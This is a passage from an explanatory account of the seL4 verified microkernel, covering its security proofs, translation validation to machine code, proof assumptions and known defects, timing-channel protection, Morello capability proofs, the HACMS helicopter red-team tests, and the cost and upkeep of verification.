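By September 2012 the team had proved confidentiality for about 98% of the kernel. Andronick, Klein and Murray (2012), in *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems*, concluded that the rest, which handled scheduling and interrupts, could not satisfy the theorem without changes. The original scheduler always ran the ready thread with the highest priority, so Intake could run only when a high-priority thread in Vault waited. That thread could therefore send Intake one bit at a time by choosing whether to wait.

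The team added a scheduler that gives each partition turns of fixed length in a fixed order. Threads still have priorities, but these matter only within a partition. Apart from one minor simplification, this was the only change to the C code. The team dealt with the other problems by restricting how a system may use the kernel:

| Restriction | Reason |
|---|---|
| Partitions take turns on a fixed schedule | One partition's activity must not affect when another runs |
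| Partitions communicate only through shared memory and one-way notifications | With ordinary messages, the sender waits for the receiver and so learns something about it |
| All interrupts are off except the timer's, so device drivers must keep checking their devices | The kernel doesn't separate one partition's interrupts from another's |
| No partition can destroy a channel to another | Both sides could notice its disappearance |
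| Devices can't write directly to memory | The model of the hardware doesn't include such writes |

The restriction on destroying channels surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when its last capability is deleted, so the effect of deleting a capability can depend on whether another partition holds one to the same object. The solution is to keep a spare copy of each capability that crosses a partition boundary in a table that no partition can reach. This copy is never deleted, so no partition can delete the last capability.

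Most of these restrictions were already common in kernels built only to separate programs, but they exclude many ordinary uses of seL4. The theorem allows information about the schedule to reach every partition, and it doesn't cover timing channels. Later versions of seL4 have a more flexible schedule. The security proofs were extended to 64-bit Arm processors in 2026.

### From C to machine code

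All these theorems were still about C code, but a processor runs machine code. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein cite a study that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. One of these could have broken seL4 without affecting any proof.

The team first compiled the verified kernel with CompCert, a compiler with its own machine-checked proof, but the result crashed. The fault was in the team's instructions to the linker, the program that combines compiled code into one file, because they relied on behaviour specific to gcc, the usual compiler. This was easy to fix, but CompCert's proof also assumes that programs obey the C standard, which the team had deliberately broken in seL4 by converting integers into pointers. The team therefore went back to gcc and, in 2013, checked the particular machine code it had produced for seL4, an approach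 called translation validation.

The starting point is a description of the Arm instruction set in HOL4, a descendant of Gordon's HOL. The description grew out of Fox's work on the ARM6, and its authors had tested it extensively against real processors. Magnus Myreen's decompiler uses it to turn machine code into a function in higher-order logic, with a proof that the code computes that function. For example, this C function averages two unsigned 32-bit integers:

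```
uint avg (uint i, uint j) { return (i + j) / 2; }
```

gcc turns it into three instructions:

```
add r0, r1, r0      add r1 to r0
lsr r0, r0, #1      shift r0 right by one bit
bx  lr              return
```

The decompiler proves a Hoare triple for each instruction and combines these into one. Under the combined triple, if the inputs are in registers r0 and r1, the code returns with (r1 + r0) >>> 1 in r0, where >>> 1 is a shift right by one bit. An automatic solver then looks for values of i and j that make (i + j) / 2 differ from (j + i) >>> 1, and finds none.

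Both versions have the same overflow bug as Bentley's binary search, so they return 0 for the inputs 4,294,967,295 and 1. Translation validation shows only that the machine code does the same as the C code, and other proofs are needed to show that the C code is correct.

Larger functions have branches, loops and memory accesses, so the team converts both versions into graphs. Each node updates a variable, chooses between two paths or calls another function. The guards from the C model become branches that lead to an error node. The solver can assume that the C version never reaches this node, because the 2009 proof established that every guard holds. It can also assume that valid pointers to different types don't overlap, which compilers rely on when they reorder memory accesses. The solver then checks each function separately, treating any functions called within it as already checked.

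A solver can't follow a loop through an unlimited number of passes. If a loop always runs four times, the compiler may replace it with four copies of its body. The tool then shows that a fifth pass is impossible and compares the two versions as code without loops. In other cases it searches for corresponding points in the two versions of the loop, guesses how their variables are related there, and proves by induction that this relation holds on every pass. The first plausible guess worked for 33 of the kernel's 43 loops, while one loop took 84 attempts.

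The team ran the check at two of gcc's optimisation levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions to compare | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Failed | 0 | 18 |
| Not covered | 26 | 62 |

Of the 26 functions missing at level 1, 21 control the hardware directly, and the 2009 proof had also left these out. Three others were start-up functions with nested loops, and two were from the optimised message code. The check therefore covered everything in the original proof. At level 2, which seL4 normally uses, gcc rearranges loops more and copies hardware instructions into other functions. By 2014 the tool could handle 214 of 266 pairs at that level. Compiling at level 1 instead makes typical kernel calls 15–25% slower.

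Sewell and colleagues found no compiler bugs in this check, though the seL4 team had run into some earlier and worked around them. They had to make small changes to the C code, such as removing unused bytes between the fields of data structures, because the tool couldn't handle the freedom these bytes gave the compiler.

The check removes the compiler and the linker from the trusted computing base. It also removes the parser that translates C into Isabelle, even though the check uses the parser's output. The 2009 proof shows that this output follows the specification, and the new check shows that the machine code follows this output. If the parser had misread the C file in a way that mattered, the machine code would behave differently from the parser's output and the check would fail.

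In exchange, one has to trust the checking tool, two automatic solvers and the description of the Arm processor. This is less to trust than a whole compiler, but Isabelle's logical kernel has not checked the result as a single theorem. A follow-up, *Formal replay of translation validation for highly optimised c*, describes work in progress on repeating the check inside Isabelle.

### Starting the system and bounding its response time

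The security theorems assume that the system starts in a state that matches the policy. seL4 gives all authority to the first program that runs, which must create every object and hand out the right capabilities. *Formally Verified System Initialisation* (Boyton, Andronick and colleagues, 2013) presents an initialiser that does this from a written description.

The description, written in a language called capDL, lists every object and the capabilities each one holds. For the two partitions, it would give Intake a capability to read and write the shared page, and Vault a capability only to read it. The team verified a translation from such descriptions to policies, so a designer who had mistakenly given Vault write access could find the mistake before running the system.

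The theorem is that the initialiser either stops the system or produces the objects and capabilities in the description, though possibly at different physical addresses. The proof covers the initialiser's algorithm, but its C code has no such proof, according to the project's documentation, seL4's *capDL Loader*.

Designers of machines such as aircraft and medical implants also need to know how quickly the kernel responds. The 2009 proof shows that every kernel call returns, but not how soon. The team built a tool that searches the machine code for the slowest possible path, using a model of the processor's cache and instruction timings. The first analysis found delays of around one second. To reduce them, the team added more points at which long operations check for interrupts. It also changed the scheduler, because the old one left waiting threads in its queues and might later have to remove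 a great many at once.

On a 532 MHz Arm processor, the kernel then ran for at most 436 microseconds without checking for interrupts and took at most 45 to handle one. An interrupt therefore waits at most 481 microseconds, while the longest delay the team observed was 95. The calculated figure is probably too high, because the tool must use worst-case values wherever the processor's documentation is vague. Makers of commercial real-time systems claim delays of a few microseconds, but those systems usually lack memory protection, and the figures usually come from tests. The analysis of seL4 is more rigorous than testing, but it isn't a machine-checked proof. People worked out some of the loop limits and ruled out impossible paths by hand, and a mistake there could make the bound too low.

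### Effort

| Work | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Integrity and authority confinement | 7.4 |
| Confidentiality | 40.7 |
| Translation validation | About 24 |
| The capDL model of the kernel and the proof that seL4 follows it | 24.4 |
| Verifying the scheduler change for faster response | 9 |

These total less than nine person-years, compared with about 20 for the proof of functional correctness. The figures for integrity and confidentiality come from a later count of each person's weekly work, which lowered the team's first estimates of 10 and 51 person-months. Almost half the work on confidentiality went into removing the open choices from the specification and repairing the older proofs. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving confidentiality directly about the C code would have taken at least another 20 person-years.

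## What the proofs assume about specifications and hardware

By 2014, seL4's theorems linked a security policy to the kernel's machine code. Each theorem holds only if the processor, the devices and the unverified parts of the kernel behave as the team assumed. The theorems are also about specifications, which may not describe what people want.

### The list of assumptions

The project's current list, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, has seven entries:

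| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on Arm) | The kernel could resume one program with another's data in its registers |
| The start-up code (about 1,200 lines) leaves the kernel in a consistent state | Two programs could start with capabilities to overlapping memory, so the invariants would be false from the beginning |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including its store of recent address translations | A program could read old data, or keep using memory the kernel had taken away |
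| The kernel's own view of memory behaves normally while it runs | The kernel could write somewhere other than where the model predicts |
| Only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly | A network card could overwrite the kernel |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | Any of the theorems could fail, for example after a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory |
| The model includes every channel through which information can flow | Secrets could leak through timing |

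Only the confidentiality proof needs the last assumption, and the project openly states that it is false.

A less obvious assumption concerns the kernel's own view of memory. The processor translates every address, including those the kernel uses, through page tables that the kernel can edit. The proof treats memory as a function from addresses to bytes, which would be wrong if the kernel changed its own mapping while running. The team identified the conditions needed to prevent this and proved that the kernel meets them. But Isabelle can't check that the team thought of every condition, so people have to trust the team's judgement.

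Direct memory access is a problem because it bypasses the kernel. A network driver runs in user mode and can't write to the kernel's memory directly, but it can tell the network card to put incoming data at any physical address, so the driver needs its own proof. On some processors, a driver can also halt the system by writing to a device register that is meant to be read-only. Such a driver needs either a proof or a verified component that checks its writes.

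The proofs once also assumed that the compiler and linker were correct. Translation validation removed that assumption on the processors it supports, provided that developers use the right compiler settings. The team also proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct down to the executable specification, and other research groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management. Nobody has yet combined these results into one proof. Even a combined proof would rest on some assumption about the physical world, as Fetzer argued in 1988.

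### Defects in verified configurations

The project counts no functional-correctness defects in verified code, but its release notes record faults that affected verified configurations of the kernel. The seL4 Foundation fixed two of them in July 2026.

A cache fault could crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm chips. A frame capability records where a program has mapped the frame, but this record goes out of date if the program then removes the page table that holds the mapping. The program could still request cache maintenance at the old address, and the kernel performed it without checking that anything was mapped there. The cache instruction then caused a fault inside the kernel and crashed the system. The proof missed this bug because it assumes that cache instructions don't affect the kernel's behaviour, which is true only if the kernel uses them correctly.

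The other fault was in how the kernel switched between guest operating systems on Arm processors. It failed to keep each guest's copy of one register separate, so one guest could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The release notes call context switching a verification assumption, though the project's list of assumptions has no separate entry for it.

seL4's *Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes an older fault. On some Arm processors, when the kernel cleared a block of memory, it didn't push the zeros all the way to main memory. A program that bypassed the cache could therefore still see the old contents. The developers thought an attack unlikely, because systems should not reuse memory across security boundaries anyway, but they conceded that the fault breaks functional correctness in a sense.

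A kernel programmer would probably call the missing check and the incomplete flush ordinary bugs, so the count is zero only if both are treated as failures of the assumptions. But all three faults were in areas that the project had openly left out of the proof.

Unverified configurations have had worse problems. In versions 13 to 15 for 64-bit Intel processors, a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it could together run their own code in kernel mode. Anyone who relies on seL4's proofs should therefore check that they cover the configuration in use.

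### Three verified distributed systems

Fonseca and colleagues looked for faults of this kind in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which have between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code and proof each. They read the code and specifications. They also ran the servers with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and made system calls fail. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they checked the others for it. The 16 bugs were in these places:

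| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | An assertion could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | Interrupting the verifier made it report success |
| Network code | 5 | A client could hide extra commands inside a request by including a line break |
| Disk code | 3 | A server erased its old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
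| Resource limits | 3 | A server ran out of stack memory when another had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind |

The stack overflow happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified function. The proof did not account for the limit on stack memory, much as Bentley's reasoning about binary search had not accounted for the limit on integer size. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its network or disk code.

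The researchers also reviewed a year of bug reports for four unverified systems that do similar work. Of the 555 bugs they sampled, 12 were in the protocols, where they had found none in the verified systems. The unverified systems were much larger and had many more users, so the bug totals aren't comparable, but the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems suggests that the proofs worked where they applied. Tests aimed only at the boundaries of the verified code detected 13 of the 16 bugs in the verified systems, so a team with a proof can concentrate its testing there.

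### Testing a specification

The seL4 project once warned that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The assertion that could never fail is an extreme case. In one of Chapar's example programs, a user uploads a photo and then posts a message about it. Anyone who sees the message should also be able to see the photo. The check looked roughly like this:

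```
post := get(Post)
if post = "Uploaded" then
    photo := get(Photo)
    assert post ≠ ""        (should be: photo ≠ "")
```

When the program reaches the assertion, post is always "Uploaded". The assertion therefore holds even on a server that loses every photo, so verifying it shows nothing.

One way to find such errors is to break the program deliberately and check whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that makes random changes to IronFleet's code. To produce a version that no longer discarded duplicate requests but still passed verification, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for a third. Another way is to derive consequences from the specification and check whether they are desirable. The same researchers combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that the counter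 could have any value after a single operation.

seL4's developers test verified code too, partly to find out whether the specification matches what they intended. Proving further properties is a more thorough check. The work on security had already exposed two ways to misuse read-only capabilities, and later proofs continued to find errors. According to seL4's *Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025), Alison Felizzi and, independently, Ryan Barry found a fault during the integrity proofs for 64-bit Arm processors. The kernel could undo a change that a virtual machine's manager had made to the machine's timer registers. seL4 already had a configuration for functional correctness on these processors, so the specification had presumably allowed this.

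Sison (2026) points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody has proved that the specification does what the manual that programmers read describes. For example, a program that calls Recv waits until another program sends it a signal. Researchers had verified the main loop of Microkit, a framework for building systems on seL4, by assuming a Hoare triple for this call. A proof of the triple has to cover at least two entries into the kernel, one that starts the wait and one that ends it, with any number of unrelated calls and interrupts in between. By July 2026, Sison's group had almost finished such proofs for a few cases.

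### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers published two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that work even when the software has no bugs. Both exploit the way fast processors execute instructions early. When a processor reaches a condition it can't evaluate yet, it predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but data it fetched in the meantime stays in the cache.

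This line of C is an example of code that is vulnerable to Spectre:

```
if (i < length) y = table[64 * list[i]];
```

An attacker supplies valid values of i until the processor predicts that the condition will be true. Then the attacker chooses an i that is far too large, so that list[i] would be a secret byte elsewhere in memory, say 7. The processor works ahead, reads the 7 and fetches table[448]. Once the check on i fails, the processor discards y. But table[448] is now in the cache, and an attacker who can detect this by timing knows that the secret is 7.

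If a program correctly checks the index i before using it to access a list, a proof that the program never uses an element outside the list would succeed. The instruction set, the standard description of a processor, defines what each instruction does to registers and memory. It leaves out caches, speculative execution and timing so that manufacturers can make faster chips.

Meltdown, a more direct attack, let a user program read kernel memory on many Intel processors. When the program tried to read that memory, the processor would work ahead with the value before reporting the violation, and the program could then recover the value from the cache in the same way. This kind of attack is relevant to seL4 because the kernel keeps its data in every program's address space.

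Neither attack contradicts a seL4 theorem. They don't change anything in memory, so integrity and functional correctness still hold. The confidentiality theorem had always excluded timing, so it never guaranteed that secrets were safe on real hardware. Spectre also made that exclusion harder to defend. People had considered hidden channels between programs a lesser threat because they need a sender inside the protected program, but Spectre can turn code that was never written to leak data into the sender.

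### Time protection

Ge, Chothia and colleagues argued in *Time Protection* (2018) that an operating system should prevent timing leaks just as it already protects memory. Whenever two partitions share part of the processor, the kernel must either divide that part between them or reset it each time it switches between them.

The kernel can divide a large cache by choosing which physical memory each partition gets, because the address of a page determines where in the cache its data can go. If pages have size P, a cache of size S with w places for each line has S / (w × P) separate regions, called colours. The Intel machine in the tests used 4 KB pages and had a 256 KB second-level cache with eight places per line, which gives 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours. The 32 KB first-level data cache has only one colour, so the kernel has to empty it instead.

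Emptying a cache takes longer if the previous partition has written a lot of data, and the next partition could measure the delay. The kernel therefore always allows the longest time that emptying could take. It also switches off interrupts that belong to other partitions, because they could reveal those partitions' activity.

The kernel is another shared resource. In one experiment, a sender made one of three system calls or did nothing every two milliseconds, while a receiver monitored the part of the cache that the kernel used. The four options were equally likely, so each choice could carry two bits. The receiver received an average of 0.79 bits per choice, or about 395 bits per second, even though the two programs had separate cache colours. When each partition had its own copy of the kernel, the average fell to 0.0006 bits per choice.

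Ge and colleagues then measured leaks through other parts of the processor. Random noise makes the estimate positive even without a leak, so they also shuffled the data 100 times to see how large it could be by chance. On the Intel machine, the results in thousandths of a bit were:

| Shared part | No protection | Time protection | Limit of what chance explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
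| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Store of address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

The leak through the second-level cache remained. Ge and colleagues blamed the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data a program is likely to need, because switching it off reduced the leak to 6.4. On an Arm machine, no leak in this set of tests exceeded what chance could explain. In another test on the Intel machine, dividing the cache stopped a spy on a different core from seeing the pattern that reveals a secret key in GnuPG, an encryption program.

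Switching partitions took about 30 microseconds instead of less than one, which matters little when each partition runs for 10 milliseconds. In a test with these time slices, programs ran at most 5.5% slower, and some ran faster because the other partition could no longer push their data out of the cache. Messages between programs became 13–15% slower on Arm and no slower on Intel.

These measurements show only that particular attacks no longer worked. A general guarantee requires both a proof and hardware that the kernel can reset completely, and neither test machine had such hardware.

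### Proving time protection

seL4's team initially considered it infeasible to prove the absence of timing channels. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) suggested avoiding the question of how long anything takes. If partitions never share any hardware state that affects timing, one can reason about who has access to which state, as in the existing confidentiality proof.

The order in which a program reads and writes memory also matters, because it affects the caches. Manufacturers don't specify this order exactly, because processors rearrange instructions. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) replaces the exact sequence with a set of "touched addresses", which contains everything the kernel might access while a partition runs. If the kernel reads one field of an object, for example, the set can include the whole object. The paper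 then proves in Isabelle that if this set always stays within the partition's share of memory, no sequence of accesses within it can affect another partition's timing. The set can therefore be much larger than necessary without weakening the result.

The proof depends on a precise list of what the hardware must do. An experimental RISC-V processor with a public design has an instruction, fence.t, that resets everything on the core and waits for a fixed time. The instruction adds 0.4% to the chip's area and closed every known timing channel on that processor.

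The theorem applies to any kernel model that tracks touched addresses correctly, but the team still has to show that seL4's specification and code do so. The existing refinement proof doesn't show this, because two programs can produce the same results while reading different addresses. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, worked on the part of the proof that connects the Haskell version to the C code. In 2026 the group was still integrating time protection into seL4's main proofs. The 2023 work covers only one processor core and partitions that don't communicate, though the group has since started on one-way communication.

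Attempting a proof also changed what the researchers want from hardware. Ge and colleagues had dealt with the kernel's few shared variables by loading them into the cache at every switch. Sison reports that verifying this requires knowing exactly how each cache decides what to discard, which manufacturers are unlikely to publish. The group now asks for an instruction that empties selected parts of the large caches, and Cheshire, a newer RISC-V platform, provides one.

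### Arm's own description, and Morello

Machine-checked proofs can also be about the instruction set itself. Researchers wrote the Arm description behind seL4's machine-code proof, but Arm has since produced an official, executable description. Researchers translate it into Sail, a language for describing instruction sets, and then into Isabelle.

They used this method on Morello, an experimental Arm processor with built-in capabilities from the CHERI research project. A capability in seL4 stays inside the kernel, but a CHERI capability is a pointer that a program holds, with an address range and a list of permissions. On Morello it has 128 bits and a separate tag bit, which ordinary writes clear, so a program can't forge one. A program with a capability for addresses 1000 to 1015 can make one for 1000 to 1007, but can't use the smaller one to recover the larger. Microsoft Research has designed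 a smaller relative of Morello, CHERIoT, for embedded devices, according to *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026).

Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues proved in *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* that no sequence of instructions lets a program increase the set of capabilities it can reach. The guarantee holds until control passes to another part of the system, for example when an error triggers the operating system's handler.

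Arm's description has 62,000 lines, which became 210,000 in Isabelle. To avoid reasoning about all of it at once, the researchers found four properties of single instructions that together imply the theorem:

- An instruction puts a capability in a register only if it can derive it from those it already has, apart from special cases for passing control.
- It stores a capability in memory only if it can derive it in the same way.
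- It uses privileged registers only with a capability that permits this.
- It accesses memory only with a capability for the right addresses and the right kind of access.

They proved once, by induction on the number of instructions, that these four properties are enough. They then had to prove them for every instruction, but a tool generated most of that proof, about 37,000 lines. They wrote another 17,500 lines by hand, including the general theorem and the proof tools. The main proof took about 24 person-months, after 23 person-months of preparation.

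Arm sent the researchers a new version of the description every week, so they could report flaws before the design was final. In one flaw, the function that narrows a capability's range could change the top bits of a bound and so extend the range. Another allowed a branch instruction to modify a sealed capability, which should be unchangeable. A third allowed an instruction to fill memory with zeros without checking for a capability. Any chip that followed the description would have had these flaws, and Arm fixed them.

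The theorem assumes that no external debugger is active and that address translation doesn't change. One lemma relies on an automatic solver whose answer Isabelle didn't check. The translation from Arm's language hasn't been proved correct either, so the researchers ran a version of it on Arm's tests, leaving out those for features it didn't fully model. It passed 98.1% as many tests as Arm's simulator did, and none of the differences affected the theorem. A later paper, *Morello-Cerise* (2025), proves a stronger property, that software components can protect themselves from unknown code.

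These proofs are about the instruction set, so they don't cover timing or show that a manufactured chip follows Arm's description. Bauereiss and colleagues expect verifying the Morello chip itself to be extremely difficult.

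## Use, cost and upkeep of verified kernels, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began paying researchers to find out whether verified software could keep hackers out of military vehicles. The programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), lasted almost five years. In its best-known test, a Boeing helicopter flew with seL4 running on its mission computer.

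### Rebuilding a helicopter's software

The Unmanned Little Bird is 32 feet long, weighs 4,700 pounds and can fly with or without a pilot. Its mission computer communicates with the ground station and manages the camera, while a separate flight computer flies the aircraft. The original mission software was a single application of about 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux, with no barriers between its parts.

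DARPA hired professional attackers, the Red Team, to test the vehicles before and after the researchers changed them. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the Red Team broke into the original helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory faults in other companies' components. The team could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

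The project to secure the helicopter and a small quadcopter cost 18 million US dollars, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. Boeing's own engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of the work on the helicopter. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe how they went about it:

1. They moved the whole Linux application into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This adds no security, but it makes the next step possible.
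2. They split the application into several parts and allowed only the necessary messages between them.
3. They rewrote the most critical parts to run directly on seL4, without Linux.

The final mission computer had these parts:

| Part | Form |
|---|---|
| Navigation and communication with the flight computer | Rewritten, directly on seL4 |
| Authentication of the ground station, and a check on which commands each station may give | New, directly on seL4 |
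| Geofence, which keeps the helicopter inside a permitted area | New, directly on seL4 |
| Network code | Ordinary C, directly on seL4 |
| Camera control | Old code in a Linux virtual machine |
| Data recorder | Old code in a second Linux virtual machine |

Most of the new code was written in Ivory, a language designed to rule out memory errors such as buffer overflows. Ivory doesn't guarantee that a program does what its author wanted.

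If seL4 enforces integrity, an attacker who takes over the camera's virtual machine can change only what that machine's capabilities allow. The worst they can do to the rest of the system is send it false camera data, so the navigation software has to check that data. An attacker who takes over the network code can alter or invent messages, but the authentication component will reject them.

This argument depends on the capabilities being correct, and a system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. Engineers therefore describe only the components and the connections between them, and a tool called CAmkES generates the detailed capDL description. CAmkES also generates an Isabelle proof that the capabilities give the components the same authority over each other as the engineers' description does.

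### What the attackers tried

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the Red Team had six weeks to attack the vehicles at the end of each of the first two phases. The team had the design documents, the source code and the compiled programs. In the first phase it could attack the quadcopter only by radio, and it failed to break in. In the second it also received administrator access to the Linux partition on board each vehicle, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded. It could run any code there but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight.

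Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes a later demonstration on the quadcopter. In an insecure version of the software, an attacker inside the Linux virtual machine found the encryption keys in memory, replaced them and took control of the aircraft. In the secure version, the attacker saw only blank memory. The attacker then started a program that endlessly copied itself, which crashed Linux and the camera software. The quadcopter kept flying, and its operator restarted the virtual machine by radio within seconds.

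The helicopter's final demonstration took place on 9 February 2017, with a safety pilot on board, and involved two attacks. For the first, the Red Team built a device from a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, and plugged it into the data recorder's USB socket. The device emulated a keyboard and typed in malware that repeatedly sent the camera the command to fold away. This disabled the camera when the helicopter ran its original software, but with the new software the malware could not leave the data recorder's virtual machine.

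For the second attack, Boeing altered the camera software to imitate a camera supplied with malware. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles whatever the camera is looking at, and the altered software reported a point on a mountain outside the permitted area. The geofence detected that the helicopter was about to leave the area and made it circle where it was. seL4 only had to stop the camera software from tampering with the geofence, since it can't detect false positions itself.

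### What the test leaves unshown

Both attacks in the final demonstration were rehearsed, and Boeing wrote one of them, though DARPA's *HACMS* describes the demonstration as a failed attempt to hack the helicopter in flight. *HACMS* adds that nobody has successfully hacked the system since. The six-week assessments are better evidence of the system's security, because the Red Team could try any attack the rules allowed.

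Cofer and colleagues report that these assessments found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the Red Team's final report, reports "an unprecedented level of security" against many important classes of attack, but says that vulnerabilities remained at the end. Both can be true, because much of the helicopter's software was never rebuilt. Draper left the details to separate reports for the government.

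The rules excluded some attacks. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct, and its design could not prevent radio jamming. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a correctness proof. The team accepted this because outsiders could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer.

The seL4 proofs almost certainly didn't apply to the kernel on the helicopter's mission computer either. The original processor lacked the hardware support for virtual machines that seL4 needed, and Boeing had replaced it with an Intel Core i7. Klein and colleagues list proofs only for 32-bit Arm processors at that time. seL4's developers later found the hole in its support for virtual machines on Intel processors that let an attacker run code in kernel mode.

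Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the kernel's theorems and the security of the whole aircraft was also informal. For example, the proofs about generated communication code covered only one of CAmkES's three kinds of connection.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from proof. The original software had no internal barriers, and the new design added them along with authentication. An unverified kernel with the same division into parts would probably have contained the fake keyboard as well. A proof matters most against an attacker who looks for a bug in the kernel itself, and a few weeks of failed attacks reveal little about how many such bugs there are. HACMS is much better evidence that ordinary engineers can rebuild an existing aircraft's software around a small kernel and still have it fly normally, since the safety pilot noticed no difference in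 handling.

### The cost of a verified line

Klein and colleagues also updated the cost of seL4, counting all the proofs about the kernel up to that time:

| | Person-years | Person-years per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| L4Ka::Pistachio, an unverified kernel of similar size | 6 | About 0.7 |
| seL4 with its proofs | 20 | 2.3 |
| Estimate for certifying the same amount of code at the highest Common Criteria level | More than 45.9 | More than 5.3 |

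By this count, a verified kernel takes about 3.3 times as much work as an ordinary one and less than half as much as one with the highest conventional certificate. The 20 person-years exclude roughly nine that the team spent on general tools and libraries by 2009. Including them brings the total to 29, still well below the 45.9 estimated for certification. That estimate comes from a cost model rather than a certified kernel, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

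Reusing existing proofs reduces the work of verifying a new system. According to Klein and colleagues, a system that fits the HACMS approach needs only person-weeks of additional proof, because the kernel's theorems already exist and the tools generate most of the rest. This applies only when dividing the system into components is enough to provide the security property. If security depends on what a large component does, that component also needs to be verified.

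Lines of code are a poor predictor of the effort a new proof will take, so Matichuk and colleagues looked for a better one in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015). They examined 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large Isabelle projects. They measured the size of each statement by counting everything it refers to, directly or through other definitions, and found that proof length grew roughly with the square of this size. For example, if a statement that depends on 100 definitions takes 200 lines to prove, one that depends on 200 should take about 800.

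Earlier work had found that effort grows in proportion to the length of a proof, so a manager could in principle estimate the effort from the statement to be proved, but only after someone has written the specification. All the data came from Isabelle, so the relationship may be different in other proof assistants.

### The cost of a change

When the kernel changes, the proof has to change too. Klein and colleagues had kept theirs up to date for almost a decade by 2014, when it had reached 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications. The Sydney group's papers give the cost of several changes, all with proofs that people wrote by hand:

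| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Cost of repairing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A call that combines a short sequence of existing calls | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
| Removal of two unsafe rights | Small | Less than one person-week |
| A scheduler that responds faster | One part of the kernel, with new invariants | 9 person-months |
| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |
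| Interrupts, address spaces and Arm page tables | 12% of the Haskell code changed and another 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

The number of changed lines doesn't predict the proof effort well. The combined call took little effort because it reused operations that the team had already verified, while reply capabilities broke proofs about other parts of the kernel.

Upkeep affects users mostly through delay. A new feature can be ready long before its proof, and until the proof is finished, users have to choose between the feature and the guarantee. This happened with seL4's configuration for mixed-criticality systems (MCS), in which important and less important programs share a processor. In the ordinary configuration, a high-priority thread that never stops can keep all lower-priority threads from running. In the MCS configuration, a thread also needs a time budget to run, for example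 2 milliseconds in every 10, and has to wait once it has used that up. Carmakers need this kind of control, but it affects so much of the kernel that verifying it took years.

### Kernels that made other trade-offs

CertiKOS, from Yale University, is seL4's closest rival. Its developers divided the kernel into many thin layers and proved each one using only the specification of the layer below. Fisher and colleagues report that an early version had 2,000 lines of code and took 18,500 lines of proof and one person-year of work. That is about nine lines of proof per line of code, compared with 48 for seL4, although seL4's figure includes its security proofs. The developers gave up speed and features in this version, which Fisher and colleagues class as a research prototype.

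A later version of CertiKOS, published in 2016, has about 6,500 lines of C and assembly code, and its proof covers running on several processor cores at once. seL4's developers have never proved their multicore kernel correct.

Hyperkernel, which researchers at the University of Washington presented in 2017, leaves the proof to an automatic solver. To make this possible, its designers required every loop in a kernel call to have a fixed limit on the number of passes. For example, when a program opens a file, the program picks an identifying number and the kernel only checks that it is free, whereas an ordinary Unix-like kernel searches for an unused number. The solver verifies the kernel in minutes, and developers can run it again after a change. However, the loop limit means that an operation like seL4's revoke, which removes however many capabilities descend from a given one, does not fit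 into a single call. Users also have to trust the solver, since no small logical kernel checks its work.

### Who maintains seL4

In April 2020 the Sydney group and its partners set up the seL4 Foundation, a non-profit, to look after the kernel and its proofs. A year later, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, stopped funding the group, which continued at the University of New South Wales. Some of the group's leading members had just started a company, Proofcraft, with June Andronick as chief executive and Gerwin Klein as chief scientist. Proofcraft has since completed several of the largest new proofs.

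Most of the money for this work still comes from governments. Proofcraft (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported its latest security proof, DARPA funds its next work on the MCS configuration, and Germany's Cyberagentur funds its multicore work. The proofs are public, so a company that relies on them has little reason to pay for them if someone else will.

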